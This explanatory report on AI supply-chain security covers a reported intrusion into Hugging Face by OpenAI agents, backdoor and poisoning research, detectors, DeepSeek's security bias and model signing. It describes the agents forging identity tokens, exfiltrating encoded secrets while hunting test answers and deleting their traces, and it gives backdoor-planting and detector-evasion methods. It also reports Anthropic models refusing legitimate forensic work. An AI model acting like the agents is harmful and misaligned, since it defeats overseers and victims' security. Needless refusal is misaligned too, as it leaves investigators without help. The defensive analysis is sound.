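| Its source code | The agents could write to it; no unauthorised changes | The hub's own software probably stayed as it was |
| Its published packages and software images | Hashes matched the expected ones | Direct evidence about the company's software, but not about weights |
| The dataset service's database | The agents read it; no sign that they wrote to it or copied it in bulk | Very little |
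| The hub's main database | The agents' attempts to connect failed | Indirect evidence that they didn't change the hub's records |
| Attempts to change things through the cloud provider | The provider's access rules blocked them | Indirect evidence that they didn't change stored files |
| Identity tokens the agents had forged | They used them only to read their own private datasets | Indirect evidence that they didn't change other people's repositories |

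Only the hash comparison tested files directly, and it covered the company's software. The summary by noze mentions no similar comparison for the roughly three million model repositories. The argument that the models were not altered is that the agents apparently never reached the systems needed to alter them, and had no reason to alter them because they were looking for answers to a test. This argument is fairly good, but it depends partly on what these intruders wanted. They held administrator rights on several clusters and a key for issuing valid identity tokens, and someone who wanted to alter a popular model could have tried harder to use both.

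As with a clean malware scan, a search that finds nothing is reassuring only if it was likely to find something. Let *p* be the chance of tampering before the investigation, and *d* the chance that the investigation would detect it. If it finds nothing, the remaining chance of tampering is

$$P(\text{tampering}\mid\text{nothing found}) = \frac{p(1-d)}{1-pd}$$

Suppose *p* is 5%. If an investigation finds nothing, the chance falls to about 0.5% if it would have detected nine cases out of ten, but only to 3.8% if it would have detected a quarter of them.

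A detection rate of a quarter is plausible for a first look. The agents had encoded and compressed much of what they sent, and noze reports that a simple scan of the logs recovered only 25% of the stolen secrets. Hugging Face found the rest after working out the encoding. Searching for stolen secrets is different from searching for altered models, but this shows why the early "no evidence" finding deserved less weight than the later findings. Even those cover only the actions that Hugging Face could recover.

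Hugging Face didn't assume that its logs were complete. It replaced credentials even on clusters that the agents had apparently never entered, and rebuilt a core cluster from scratch. Delinea argues that this was the right response, because a company can't prove what intruders didn't reach when many systems share long-lived credentials. Delinea sells the short-lived credentials that it recommends instead, but its argument holds whoever supplies them.

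### What an outsider could check

Some users could test the statement about models without Hugging Face's cooperation. Anyone who had kept a copy of a model from before July 9, or had recorded the hashes of its files, could download the same version again and compare. A mismatch would show that a file had changed, but not who had changed it. Companies with internal copies of their models were best placed to do this, and copies on other hubs would also work if they predated the intrusion.

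People who downloaded a model for the first time in August had no earlier copy to compare it with. They couldn't use the hash shown on the hub to rule out tampering, since the hash came from the hub too.

Outsiders could have pooled their old copies, though even a large effort would leave gaps. Suppose they checked 30,000 randomly chosen repositories out of three million and found no changes. If one repository in 10,000 had been altered, the chance of missing every altered one would be

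$$(1 - 0.0001)^{30{,}000} \approx 0.05$$

They could therefore be fairly confident that fewer than about 300 repositories had changed. But an attacker who altered just one model would have a 99% chance of escaping such a check. An attacker would probably choose a popular model, so it would make more sense to check the most downloaded models first, which also have the most old copies. If only the author ever downloaded a model, the author may be the only person who could check it. If authors signed their files with keys that the hub never held, anyone could detect a replaced file without needing an old copy.

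Outsiders cannot check the rest of Hugging Face's account this way, because the evidence is in the company's private logs. When the timeline came out, noze noted that it was the victim's own report and that no independent forensic analysis had confirmed it. Hugging Face had hired outside specialists, but by August 16 Dubach had found no published results from them or from the separate reviews OpenAI had announced.

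One of those reviews came from METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Its staff read the agents' transcripts at OpenAI for a period OpenAI had defined, June 26 to July 13. The transcripts are valuable evidence of what the agents did and tried to do, because after most break-ins nobody can read the intruder's own record. However, reading them is different from examining the files on Hugging Face.

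Other outside evidence turned up by accident, because the agents had used a public link-shortening service to assemble their programs and the links stayed online after the attack. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, published on September 25, describes how a group of researchers followed the links and pieced together more than 80,000 fragments of attack code and data. The researchers report that the agents searched Hugging Face's internal chat and tried to delete traces of their work. They say nobody had made these details public before.

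Hugging Face confirmed that the material matched its own findings, which supports its reconstruction. It knew that the agents had used link shorteners, but not about this collection of links, which had been public for over two months. The links contained credentials for its systems, but Hugging Face had already revoked them in July. Its decision to replace credentials widely therefore protected it against a leak it hadn't found.

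The detail in Hugging Face's account is a reason to believe it. A company that only wanted to reassure its customers would probably not have described its own set-up errors or the alarm that failed to reach its staff. Hugging Face also revised its account as it learned more. On July 16 it reported that both of the agents' entry routes let them run code, but in the later timeline it reported that the first only let them read files. Dubach lists further corrections, including one to how long the intrusion lasted. This openness about mistakes is good evidence of honesty, but Hugging Face could still have overlooked something.

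### What the platform promises

Hugging Face promises less in its terms of service than many users probably assume. Like most online platforms, it provides its service "as is", with no guarantee that the service is secure or free of errors, and makes users responsible for what they upload. Its content policy prohibits users from uploading malware, which entitles the company to remove a malicious file once someone finds it but doesn't assure people that the files they download are clean.

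Users tend to infer such an assurance from things like the company's reputation, the scan results beside each file and the well-known labs that publish there. A large customer may get more from a contract with Hugging Face than the public terms offer, but someone who downloads a free model is in a weak position to demand anything if the file has been altered.

Hugging Face's advice after the intrusion was similarly limited. It recommended that users replace their access tokens and review recent activity on their accounts. Both are sensible, because an intruder with a publisher's token could change that publisher's models. But the disclosure didn't explain how to check models users had already downloaded, or provide a list of hashes to check them against.

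### One hub for most of the world's open models

More than 200,000 companies use Hugging Face, according to Huang, and the model catalogues of Google and Microsoft draw on it too. If an intruder replaced a popular model there, those catalogues could pass the altered file to customers who had never visited the hub. Relying on one hub also makes tampering harder to notice, because a file stored only there can't be compared with another copy.

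Spreading the same models over ten small hubs would limit the damage from any one break-in, but there would probably be more break-ins. A small hub could hardly afford the kind of staff who reconstructed 17,600 actions in two weeks. The other hubs that Siddiq and colleagues compared did less than Hugging Face to protect their users. One large hub with independent copies elsewhere might be safer, as long as the copies don't update automatically when the original changes.

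Everyone who relies on the hub also relies on its owner. On September 3, 2026, seven weeks after the disclosure, Nvidia announced that it would buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn* (Stanciuc, 2026) puts the price at about 86 times Hugging Face's revenue, which implies revenue of roughly $150 million. Nvidia is most likely paying for the hub's position between the people who make open models and those who use them, since current sales evidently don't explain the price.

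The purchase has not closed. Tech.eu's *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (2026) gave the first half of 2027 as the expected closing date, and EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reported on December 4 that this was still the plan, if regulators approve. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said the upheaval at Nvidia, where Huang lost and regained the top job in November, had not stopped the deal.

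Nvidia sells the chips on which most people train and run models, so the obvious objection to the deal is that it could use the hub to disadvantage rival chipmakers. In his announcement, Huang promises that Hugging Face will stay open to models from every developer, that users can choose their own hardware and cloud provider, and that nobody will need Nvidia's chips to use the platform. EconoTimes adds that the hub would remain independent and not favour Nvidia's hardware.

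Users could check some of these promises. If models stopped working on a competitor's chips, the competitor would soon complain. Subtler favouritism, such as giving Nvidia's formats new features first, would be harder to prove. The pledges also come from a company announcement, which later management could abandon more easily than a contract.

They don't cover the signals that people use to choose a model. Huang describes Nvidia as the largest contributor of open models and data to Hugging Face, with more than 500 models. After the purchase, one company would publish models, calculate the trending list on which they compete, and control how the hub displays scan results for its own files and its rivals'. Hugging Face already publishes a few models of its own, so the purchase would make an existing conflict of interest much larger. Publishing the formula for the trending list would let outsiders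 look for bias.

A change of owner resembles the re-registered account names in that the address stays the same while the party behind it changes. But Nvidia announced its takeover months in advance, regulators have to approve it, and the buyer is a public company with a reputation to lose. Users who object have time to copy the models they need. Nvidia had also invested in Hugging Face before, so the hub was already not entirely independent of chipmakers.

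The purchase could also improve security. Huang says that Nvidia's engineers can help make the platform safer and more reliable. The July intrusion exploited ordinary configuration errors, such as a shared credential with too many permissions, which a company with more staff might have found earlier. But larger companies make such errors too, and connecting two companies' systems can introduce new ones.

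### Investigating with a downloaded model

During the investigation, Hugging Face was itself a customer of an AI provider. It wanted models to help decode the agents' programs and sort through the logs, and first tried Opus and Fable through Anthropic's online service. According to Forlini, the models' safety restrictions led them to refuse much of the work. The requests contained real attack commands, and Hugging Face complained that such restrictions cannot distinguish investigators from attackers.

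Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own servers. By its own estimate, the analysis took hours instead of days. For this purpose, the downloaded model was safer than a service from a well-known American lab, because no outside provider could refuse a request and neither the attackers' data nor the stolen credentials in the logs had to leave the company.

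According to noze, Hugging Face used a quantised copy of GLM-5.2 that Nvidia had published, so it still depended on Z.ai's training and Nvidia's conversion, much as the person with the medical model on a laptop depends on a lab and a repackager. It no longer needed anyone's continuing permission, because a file on its own servers kept working whatever Z.ai or Nvidia decided. The database logs and the comparison of hashes didn't depend on the model's judgement, so a mistake by GLM-5.2 wouldn't have invalidated all of the findings.

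Hugging Face advises other companies to have a capable model "vetted and ready before an incident". A company can fairly easily test a model's ability to decode attack programs by trying it on old ones, but detecting a backdoor that makes the model overlook certain attacks is much harder.

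## Backdoored weights: relying on how a model was trained

A backdoor that makes a model overlook certain attacks is in the model's weights. The file contains no program for a malware scanner to find and no template to read, and the model works normally for almost everyone.

### PoisonGPT

In 2023 the company Mithril Security edited GPT-J-6B, an open language model from the research group EleutherAI, to give one false answer, that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the moon. It published the edited model on Hugging Face under the lookalike name EleuterAI, as Huynh and Hardouin describe in *PoisonGPT*.

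They used a published method called ROME, short for Rank-One Model Editing, which treats one of the model's weight matrices as a look-up table. The matrix *W* turns a vector *k*, which represents a subject such as "first man who landed on the moon", into a vector that carries what the model knows about it. ROME adds a correction made from two vectors, *u* and *v*:

$$W' = W + uv^\top, \qquad W'k = Wk + (v^\top k)\,u$$

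The method chooses *u* to replace the old fact with the new one, and *v* so that $v^\top k$ is 1 for the chosen subject and close to 0 for others. The model's answers about other subjects therefore hardly change.

On ToxiGen, a standard benchmark of how models handle hateful statements about groups of people, the edited model's accuracy differed from the original's by only 0.1%. This shows that the edit did little other damage, but it is weak evidence that benchmarks can't detect such edits, because ToxiGen doesn't test facts about astronauts. A quiz on the history of space travel would have caught the false claim, but no benchmark covers every fact, and an attacker can choose a fact that the popular benchmarks leave out.

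The demonstration was fairly mild. According to the AI Incident Database, the fake page carried a warning that it did not belong to the real EleutherAI and was for research only, and Huynh later said that Mithril had been in contact with Hugging Face but hadn't mentioned the upload. Hugging Face disabled the repository. Mithril was promoting its own tool for proving where a model came from, and the article ends by inviting readers to join the waiting list.

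Anyone who asked PoisonGPT about the moon landing got the false answer, so one user could expose it. A backdoor is harder to discover because it stays inactive until the input contains a trigger the attacker chose.

### How training plants a backdoor

The idea dates from at least 2013, when the researcher Geigel hid a malicious payload in a neural network's weights and activated it with a trigger sequence, according to *You Are the Trigger* (2026). The best-known early demonstration is BadNets, a 2017 paper from New York University. BadNets trained a network to recognise traffic signs but to mistake a stop sign with a small sticker on it for a speed limit sign. The backdoor still did damage after the network was retrained on Swedish signs.

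Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce the error on a set of examples. An attacker adds some examples that contain a trigger *t* and the attacker's chosen answer *y\**. If *f* is the model and ℓ measures the error on one example, training then minimises

$$\sum_{\text{clean}} \ell\big(f(x),\,y\big) \;+\; \sum_{\text{poisoned}} \ell\big(f(x+t),\,y^{*}\big)$$

A large model can easily make both sums small. It learns its ordinary task from the clean examples and an exception from the poisoned ones. A test without the trigger measures only the first sum, so the model can get an excellent score and still have the backdoor.

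In a language model, the trigger can be a meaningless word placed anywhere in the prompt, a writing style such as that of the Bible or Shakespeare, or a particular sentence structure. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) tests all three. A defender who searches for strange words will not find a trigger made of ordinary words in an unusual style.

A backdoor can work largely through parts the model already needs, rather than adding a separate part that an inspector could look for. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studies models with up to 24 billion weights that switch to another language when they meet a trigger. It compares the ten attention heads (components that relate the parts of a text to one another) most involved in processing the trigger with the ten most involved in choosing the output language. The reported overlap corresponds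 to between three and six shared heads, depending on the model.

### The experiment with 250 documents

An attacker can plant a backdoor in a model without training it, because labs train language models on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Researchers used to assume that the attacker had to control a fixed percentage of this text, such as 0.1%, which is an enormous amount for a large model. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) tested this assumption.

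The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and gave larger models proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred randomly chosen tokens. The models were supposed to learn to produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise.

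The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size. The researchers measured its success by perplexity, which is higher the less predictable a text is. An increase of 50 meant the text had visibly deteriorated, and every model poisoned with 250 or more documents showed an increase of more than 200. For the largest model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text. That model had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text did not weaken the effect.

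The team found the same pattern when it trained existing models further. In one experiment, it trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests containing a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again determined the attack's success, even when the team increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

The researchers chose gibberish, a harmless output, because they could measure it during pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from raw text. They don't know whether more complicated behaviour, such as an agent misusing its tools in certain situations, would need more poisoned documents. They also didn't test whether the backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and earlier studies of this question are inconclusive. When they continued training a model on clean text, a backdoor that switched its language from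 English to German slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how the poisoned examples had been mixed in.

Still, getting 250 documents into a training set is not very difficult. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter enough of Wikipedia to poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a public training dataset. That is roughly 1,700 times the share that was enough to backdoor the largest model.

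A lab is unlikely to notice so few documents by reading samples. If 250 of its 260 million training documents were poisoned and its staff read 10,000 chosen at random, they would have about a 1% chance of seeing a poisoned one. An automatic filter could find gibberish, but probably not fluent text that teaches the model a subtler habit.

An honest lab can therefore publish a backdoored model without knowing it. In the case of the medical model on the laptop, the lab, the person who trained it further and the person who quantised it could all be careful and well-meaning, and the user could still receive a backdoor planted by a stranger who edited some web pages. The further training on medical texts might have weakened the backdoor, but none of these people would know there was anything to check.

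### A proof that some backdoors can't be found

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) proves that a skilled attacker can completely hide some backdoors in classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories.

One concerns a defender who can only send inputs to the model and look at the answers. The attacker uses a digital signature scheme, in which a secret key produces signatures and a public key checks them. From a normal classifier *h*, the attacker builds

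$$\tilde{h}(x) = \begin{cases} y^{*} & \text{if } x \text{ contains a valid signature} \\ h(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The signature can be hidden in tiny changes to the input, such as the last digits of its numbers. A defender without the secret key would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the two classifiers differ. If forgery is infeasible, as cryptographers assume, the defender can't feasibly find the backdoor by testing inputs. But someone who downloads an open-weight model can also look inside it and might see the signature check.

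The other result covers this case, but only for certain learning methods. These methods pass the data through randomly chosen functions and then learn how much weight to give each one. An attacker who secretly controls the random choices can plant a backdoor that nobody can detect, even with the weights and all the training data. The attacker can use the prescribed method and data, and tamper only with the randomness. This proof, too, assumes that certain mathematical problems are hard.

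The paper concludes that detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible under standard cryptographic assumptions. This means that no detector can work against every possible attacker, though a particular detector may still catch a particular backdoor. Large language models don't learn by the methods in the second proof, and an attacker who plants documents on the web controls neither the model's design nor the random numbers used in training. Backdoors planted in this cruder way may well leave traces.

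For some model designs, the proof rules out certifying that a model has no backdoor. An article in War on the Rocks goes a little further, arguing that certification can never rule out a backdoor, even in a medium-sized model. The theorem doesn't cover every design, but nobody has a method that could provide such a guarantee. Training the model again and comparing the weights is impractical, for the reasons given in the section on xz.

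### What detectors can find

In practice, detectors look for the traces that ordinary backdoors leave. Microsoft's 2026 paper *Trigger in the Haystack* describes a scanner for open-weight language models. Language models memorise parts of their training data, so the scanner can get a backdoored model to reproduce some of the poisoned examples. It then looks for recurring phrases, tests them as possible triggers, and ranks them by how they change the model's output and attention.

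*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises the results. The scanner detected 36 of 41 models trained to give one fixed output after the trigger, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With a harder backdoor, which made models write insecure code, it reconstructed a working trigger for most, but not all, of six models. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights, so the test provides little evidence about the largest models.

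Thirteen clean models are too few to show that a scanner's false alarm rate is low enough for a large hub. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would have roughly a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13.

The scanner also works best when the trigger is a fixed phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's starting assumption on a backdoor triggered instead by obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. Of 512 short texts the model wrote without a prompt, only one related to the backdoor, and it would not have triggered it. The researchers didn't run Microsoft's complete scanner, but when the trigger is an attitude, there are few recurring phrases for a scanner to find.

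Some triggers are less precise than their makers intended, which helps defenders. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the planted trigger could also produce the harmful answers. But in the experiments by Souly and colleagues, similar-looking triggers mostly had no effect. An attacker who trains the model to ignore similar triggers probably makes the backdoor harder to find.

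A detector can also search the weights for a trigger without running the model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) tested such a method on 14 ordinary backdoors in two small language models. In every case, the top-ranked candidate in the whole vocabulary was part of the real trigger. Khilar then trained eight models with a penalty meant to defeat the method. The trigger still ranked first in some of the places examined, but no longer overall, and the paper doesn't solve this problem. An attacker who knows how a detector works can adapt to it, just as attackers can test pickle files against a malware scanner.

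A defender who doesn't know a backdoor's trigger can also try to detect when the backdoor becomes active by using a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that probes distinguished imminent bad behaviour from normal operation almost perfectly in models that researchers had deliberately backdoored. Someone who runs an open-weight model can use a probe because they have access to this activity, which customers of an online service usually don't.

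Detecting a backdoor this way doesn't necessarily disable it. *LLM Forensics* (2026), from the French institute Inria, studied harmless backdoors that made models continue English text in French or German. Some internal features identified the trigger with near-perfect accuracy but did not control what the model did next. The researchers could suppress the behaviour by removing other features.

In all these tests, researchers made the backdoors themselves, often with published recipes. The success rates therefore measure how well detectors find known kinds of backdoor, and they may be much lower against someone trying to avoid detection.

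### DeepSeek's code and the word "Tibet"

People who distrust Chinese open-weight models often point to such hidden behaviour. In the dispute over these models, people can easily mistake a measurement of a model's behaviour for proof of its makers' intent, or the makers' country for evidence of both.

The most cited measurement comes from CrowdStrike, an American security software company. Its *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) tested DeepSeek-R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, on 50 programming tasks. The researchers added 121 combinations of irrelevant details about the customer to each task, such as "for a financial institution based in Tibet", and sent each prompt five times. Another language model graded the 30,250 answers for security. In a manual check of 85 answers, the grader identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

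The share of DeepSeek-R1's programs that were vulnerable rose from 19% without such details to 27.2% when the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but it is closer to 43%, or about eight percentage points. Mentions of the Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also led to significantly less secure code.

The Tibet figure alone could be a matter of luck. Each combination produced 250 answers. If the baseline also rests on 250, the standard error of the difference is

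$$\sqrt{\frac{0.19 \times 0.81}{250} + \frac{0.272 \times 0.728}{250}} \approx 0.038$$

or nearly four percentage points. Chance would produce a difference at least this large about 3% of the time, and with 121 combinations CrowdStrike could expect three or four such results. The pattern is more convincing, since chance has no reason to favour topics that the Chinese government considers sensitive.

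In CrowdStrike's tests, DeepSeek-R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always complied. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes planned a complete answer in its reasoning and then refused in one sentence. CrowdStrike ran the downloaded weights without DeepSeek's app or online service, so an outside filter can't explain the refusals.

As with a backdoor, words unrelated to the task make the result worse. But someone chooses a backdoor's trigger, and CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. CrowdStrike suggests that training the model to follow Chinese rules on political content gave these words negative associations, which then affected unrelated work, but it says it lacks the information to determine the cause. Its article includes no response from DeepSeek.

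The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, was less careful, headlining its summary *DeepSeek May Intentionally Produce Malicious Code Due to Chinese Political Bias* (2025). The measurements offer little support for "intentionally". A saboteur would want flaws that appear reliably and that only the saboteur knows how to use, but DeepSeek-R1 just made its usual mistakes somewhat more often, in response to words that any critic of China would think to test. Lawfare's *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* discusses the finding alongside an American model, since developers elsewhere can also build their views into a model.

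Whatever the cause, a customer in Tibet would get worse code. The effect can also spread to derived models. CrowdStrike tested a smaller model that DeepSeek made by training Meta's Llama on DeepSeek-R1's answers, and its biases were often more extreme than R1's. Someone who knew only that this model was based on Llama would not have expected them.

### What the US government measured

In September 2025, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. Agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those based on the American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in their tasks. The same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests that used a common technique for getting around safety rules, compared with 8% for the American models.

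CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as American models did. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives one DeepSeek model's rates as 5% in English and 12% in Chinese, compared with 2 to 3% for American models.

Anyone can measure these weaknesses and biases by asking the model questions. None of CAISI's key findings concerns a backdoor. The hijacking result is arguably more urgent for a company than a hypothetical backdoor, because any outsider who can email the agent can exploit it. But a model that is easy to hijack may simply have had less safety training. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, nevertheless said the results showed "why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted".

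Later results show why a model's country of origin is a poor substitute for testing it. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) examined the Chinese model that Hugging Face used in its investigation that month. None of the publicly available hijacking attacks succeeded against it. It also withstood CAISI's own automated attacks for longer than other open-weight models, though not as long as closed American ones. The report has sections on capabilities, agent security and safeguards, but none on backdoors. CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own servers, so its results apply to the weights a company would download from the hub.

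### The chairmen's report and the companies that use Chinese models

On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) published the results of a seven-month investigation. They compare Chinese models to Huawei network equipment, which spread through the United States because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. They warn that models may behave differently "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". Their five main findings don't include a deliberate backdoor, though the report also has a classified annex.

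The argument about country of origin doesn't depend on such a discovery. In an earlier letter to Airbnb, the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China pointed out that Chinese law compels companies to assist the security authorities on request. If a government can order a developer to plant a backdoor and nobody can reliably detect one, avoiding that developer is a reasonable precaution for the most sensitive systems. But the law is not evidence that the Chinese government has given such an order.

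The comparison with Huawei fits only partly. Network equipment depends on its maker for updates, whereas weights on a company's own server don't change and can't communicate over a network by themselves. But the chairmen rightly note that a model is harder to trace than a radio on a tower, because people adapt it, rename it and build it into other products.

Where a model runs also affects which concerns apply. According to the Washington Examiner's *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models*, the chairmen worried that sensitive prompts might end up on systems outside Airbnb's control. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports the chairmen's finding that Airbnb runs its own versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One of these models handles about 80,000 customer interactions a day. This setup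 keeps the prompts from Alibaba but doesn't remove any bias or backdoor in the weights.

DoorDash, the food delivery company, told the committees that it had approved and made significant use of 25 families of Chinese models. It said it could replace most of them almost immediately, although one built into a larger system might take up to six months. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that none of the companies under investigation immediately answered a request for comment.

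In a letter to DoorDash that the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published in July, the chairmen acknowledged that companies have practical reasons to use Chinese models, which can be capable, cheaper and easier to customise, and reduce dependence on a few suppliers. Nvidia's Jensen Huang told Axios that excellent open-source models "should be used", as quoted by CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. Nvidia benefits from their use, whoever made them. The CNAS article favours neither banning the models nor ignoring their risks, and calls for better evidence about those risks.

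The chairmen recommend barring Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, with narrow exceptions, and from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. This would reduce the risk that a foreign government orders a developer to plant a backdoor. It would not protect against poisoned web pages, since American labs also train on the public web and an attacker in any country can write 250 documents.

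They also recommend testing Chinese models systematically, which would help with biases like the one CrowdStrike found. CrowdStrike advises companies to test a model in the setting where they will use it instead of relying on general benchmarks. Companies can also review the code a model writes, because a missing password check is a flaw whether it comes from sabotage, political training or an ordinary mistake.

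A rule based on country also requires people to know which model they are using. Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its programming tool Cursor, on a base model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to the chairmen's report, this became public only after an independent developer identified the base model, so until then most of Cursor's users could not decide whether to rely on Moonshot.

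## Model signing: an attempt to put checks in place of assumptions

Even people who know which model they are using usually can't confirm that its files came from the publisher named on the page. At an industry meeting in September 2024, one participant called this an open problem, according to *S3C2 Summit 2024-09* (2025).

Ordinary software has long used digital signatures for this purpose. In April 2025 OpenSSF, a foundation that works on the security of open-source software, released version 1.0 of a program for signing models. A description of the program's signature format, OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), followed in June. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* names Nvidia and the security firm HiddenLayer as partners in the work.

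### How OMS signs a folder of files

The publisher signs with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains how OMS applies this to a model. The signing program calculates a hash of every file, including the weights, settings and tokenizer. It lists the hashes in a manifest, signs the manifest, and saves the result as a separate file, so the model doesn't change.

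To check a model, the user's program first confirms that the signature σ fits the manifest *m* and the public key *pk*. It then hashes each downloaded file *f* again and compares the result with the hash *h* in the manifest:

$$\text{valid} \iff \mathrm{Verify}(pk, m, \sigma) = 1 \ \text{ and } \ H(f_i) = h_i \ \text{ for every file } i$$

Suppose the person who trained the medical model signed three files, and someone later added a sentence to the chat template that recommends one brand of medicine. The hashes here are invented and shortened.

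| File | Hash in the signed manifest | Hash of the downloaded file |
|---|---|---|
| `config.json` | 3f9a… | 3f9a… |
| `chat_template.jinja` | 81c2… | d07e… |
| `model.safetensors` | b64d… | b64d… |

Verification fails because the template's hash no longer matches the one in the manifest, even though the weights are unchanged. The attacker could write the new hash into the manifest, but then the signature wouldn't match the manifest. The attacker could also sign the altered manifest with a different key. That signature would be mathematically valid, so the user would detect the change only if they knew whose signature to expect.

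Signing works here only if the manifest includes the template. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that succeeds when publishers sign only the weights but fails when they sign the whole release and users check it. It adds that open hubs rarely apply signing this complete. Added files are another gap, because a new Python file has no hash in the manifest to compare against. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the AI security industry coalition CoSAI, suggests that hubs could reject models with files not listed in the manifest.

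### A key that lasts ten minutes

The user still needs to know whose key it is. OMS supports several options for this, including a company's own certificates, a bare key pair, and Sigstore, a free signing service for open-source software. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) describes Sigstore step by step.

The publisher logs in to an identity provider, such as Google or Microsoft, and receives a token that confirms who they are. Their computer creates a new pair of keys. Sigstore's certificate authority checks the token and issues a certificate, typically valid for about ten minutes, that links the public key to the publisher's identity. The publisher signs the model, submits the signature and certificate to a public log, and never needs the private key again. The log entry shows that the signing took place while the certificate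 was valid, so the signature can still be verified after the certificate expires.

Sigstore can add entries to the log but can't quietly remove or change them, because the log combines its entries in a tree of hashes. With four entries, the tree is

$$h_{12} = H(h_1 \| h_2), \qquad h_{34} = H(h_3 \| h_4), \qquad \text{root} = H(h_{12} \| h_{34})$$

where ‖ means joining two values together. To prove that the third entry is in the log, Sigstore supplies $h_4$ and $h_{12}$. Anyone can combine them with $h_3$ and see whether the result equals the published root. For 100 million entries, such a proof needs only about 27 hashes.

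A thief who takes over a publisher's Google account can still sign a malicious model. The signature will appear in the log, but someone has to check the log to notice it. The signing program's PyPI page, *A tool for signing and verifying ML models*, tells publishers to monitor the log for signatures in their name.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that whoever controlled a certain identity signed a model's files, and that the files haven't changed since. It doesn't show whether that identity deserves trust or whether the model is safe. For example, a lab that unknowingly trained on 250 poisoned documents would sign the backdoored model in good faith.

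Three of the attacks described earlier show the difference:

- **A lookalike account.** The publisher of the fake Privacy Filter could have signed it validly under the name "Open-OSS", so verification would have failed only for users who asked for OpenAI's signature.
- **A re-registered name.** A stranger who takes over DentalAI's old address can't sign with the company's email identity, so users who know that identity would notice the change.
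- **A compromised platform.** An intruder who alters a file on the hub's servers can't produce the author's signature for it, so the check fails.

The last two results depend on an identity that the hub doesn't control. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes an experiment on Google's Kaggle in which the hub signed each model automatically during upload, using the uploader's identity on the hub. This is convenient, but a stranger who re-registered an account name might receive the old owner's signing identity. The hub could also alter a file before signing it. The intruders at Hugging Face in July 2026 held a key for issuing valid identity tokens. If Sigstore had accepted the hub's tokens, the intruders might have been able to sign as other people.

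CoSAI writes that signing completely eliminates the risk of a malicious or compromised distributor altering a model. That is true only if the author signs the model before uploading it, with an identity outside the hub's control, and the user verifies the signature.

Pinning also reveals changes to files, but only those made since the user chose a version. *Signing is for the bad days* (Nesbitt, 2026) points out that a recorded hash can't show "whether they were ever the right bytes". A signature also shows that a particular publisher vouched for the files, and it lets users check that publisher's new versions without getting a new hash from somewhere else.

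### The argument for signing models now

Meiklejohn and colleagues argue that users have to take everything on a hub at face value, because nothing stops a publisher from lying in a model card. They list attacks at almost every stage of producing a model. In 2024, for example, ByteDance reportedly fired an intern for interfering with a training run, and researchers had earlier found 1,681 leaked Hugging Face access tokens.

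They doubt that technical measures can prevent most such attacks, since many rely on deceiving people. They therefore aim to detect misbehaviour, using an approach borrowed from website certificates. In 2011 attackers broke into DigiNotar, a company that issued certificates confirming websites' identities. Public logs of all such certificates followed, so that site owners could spot false ones.

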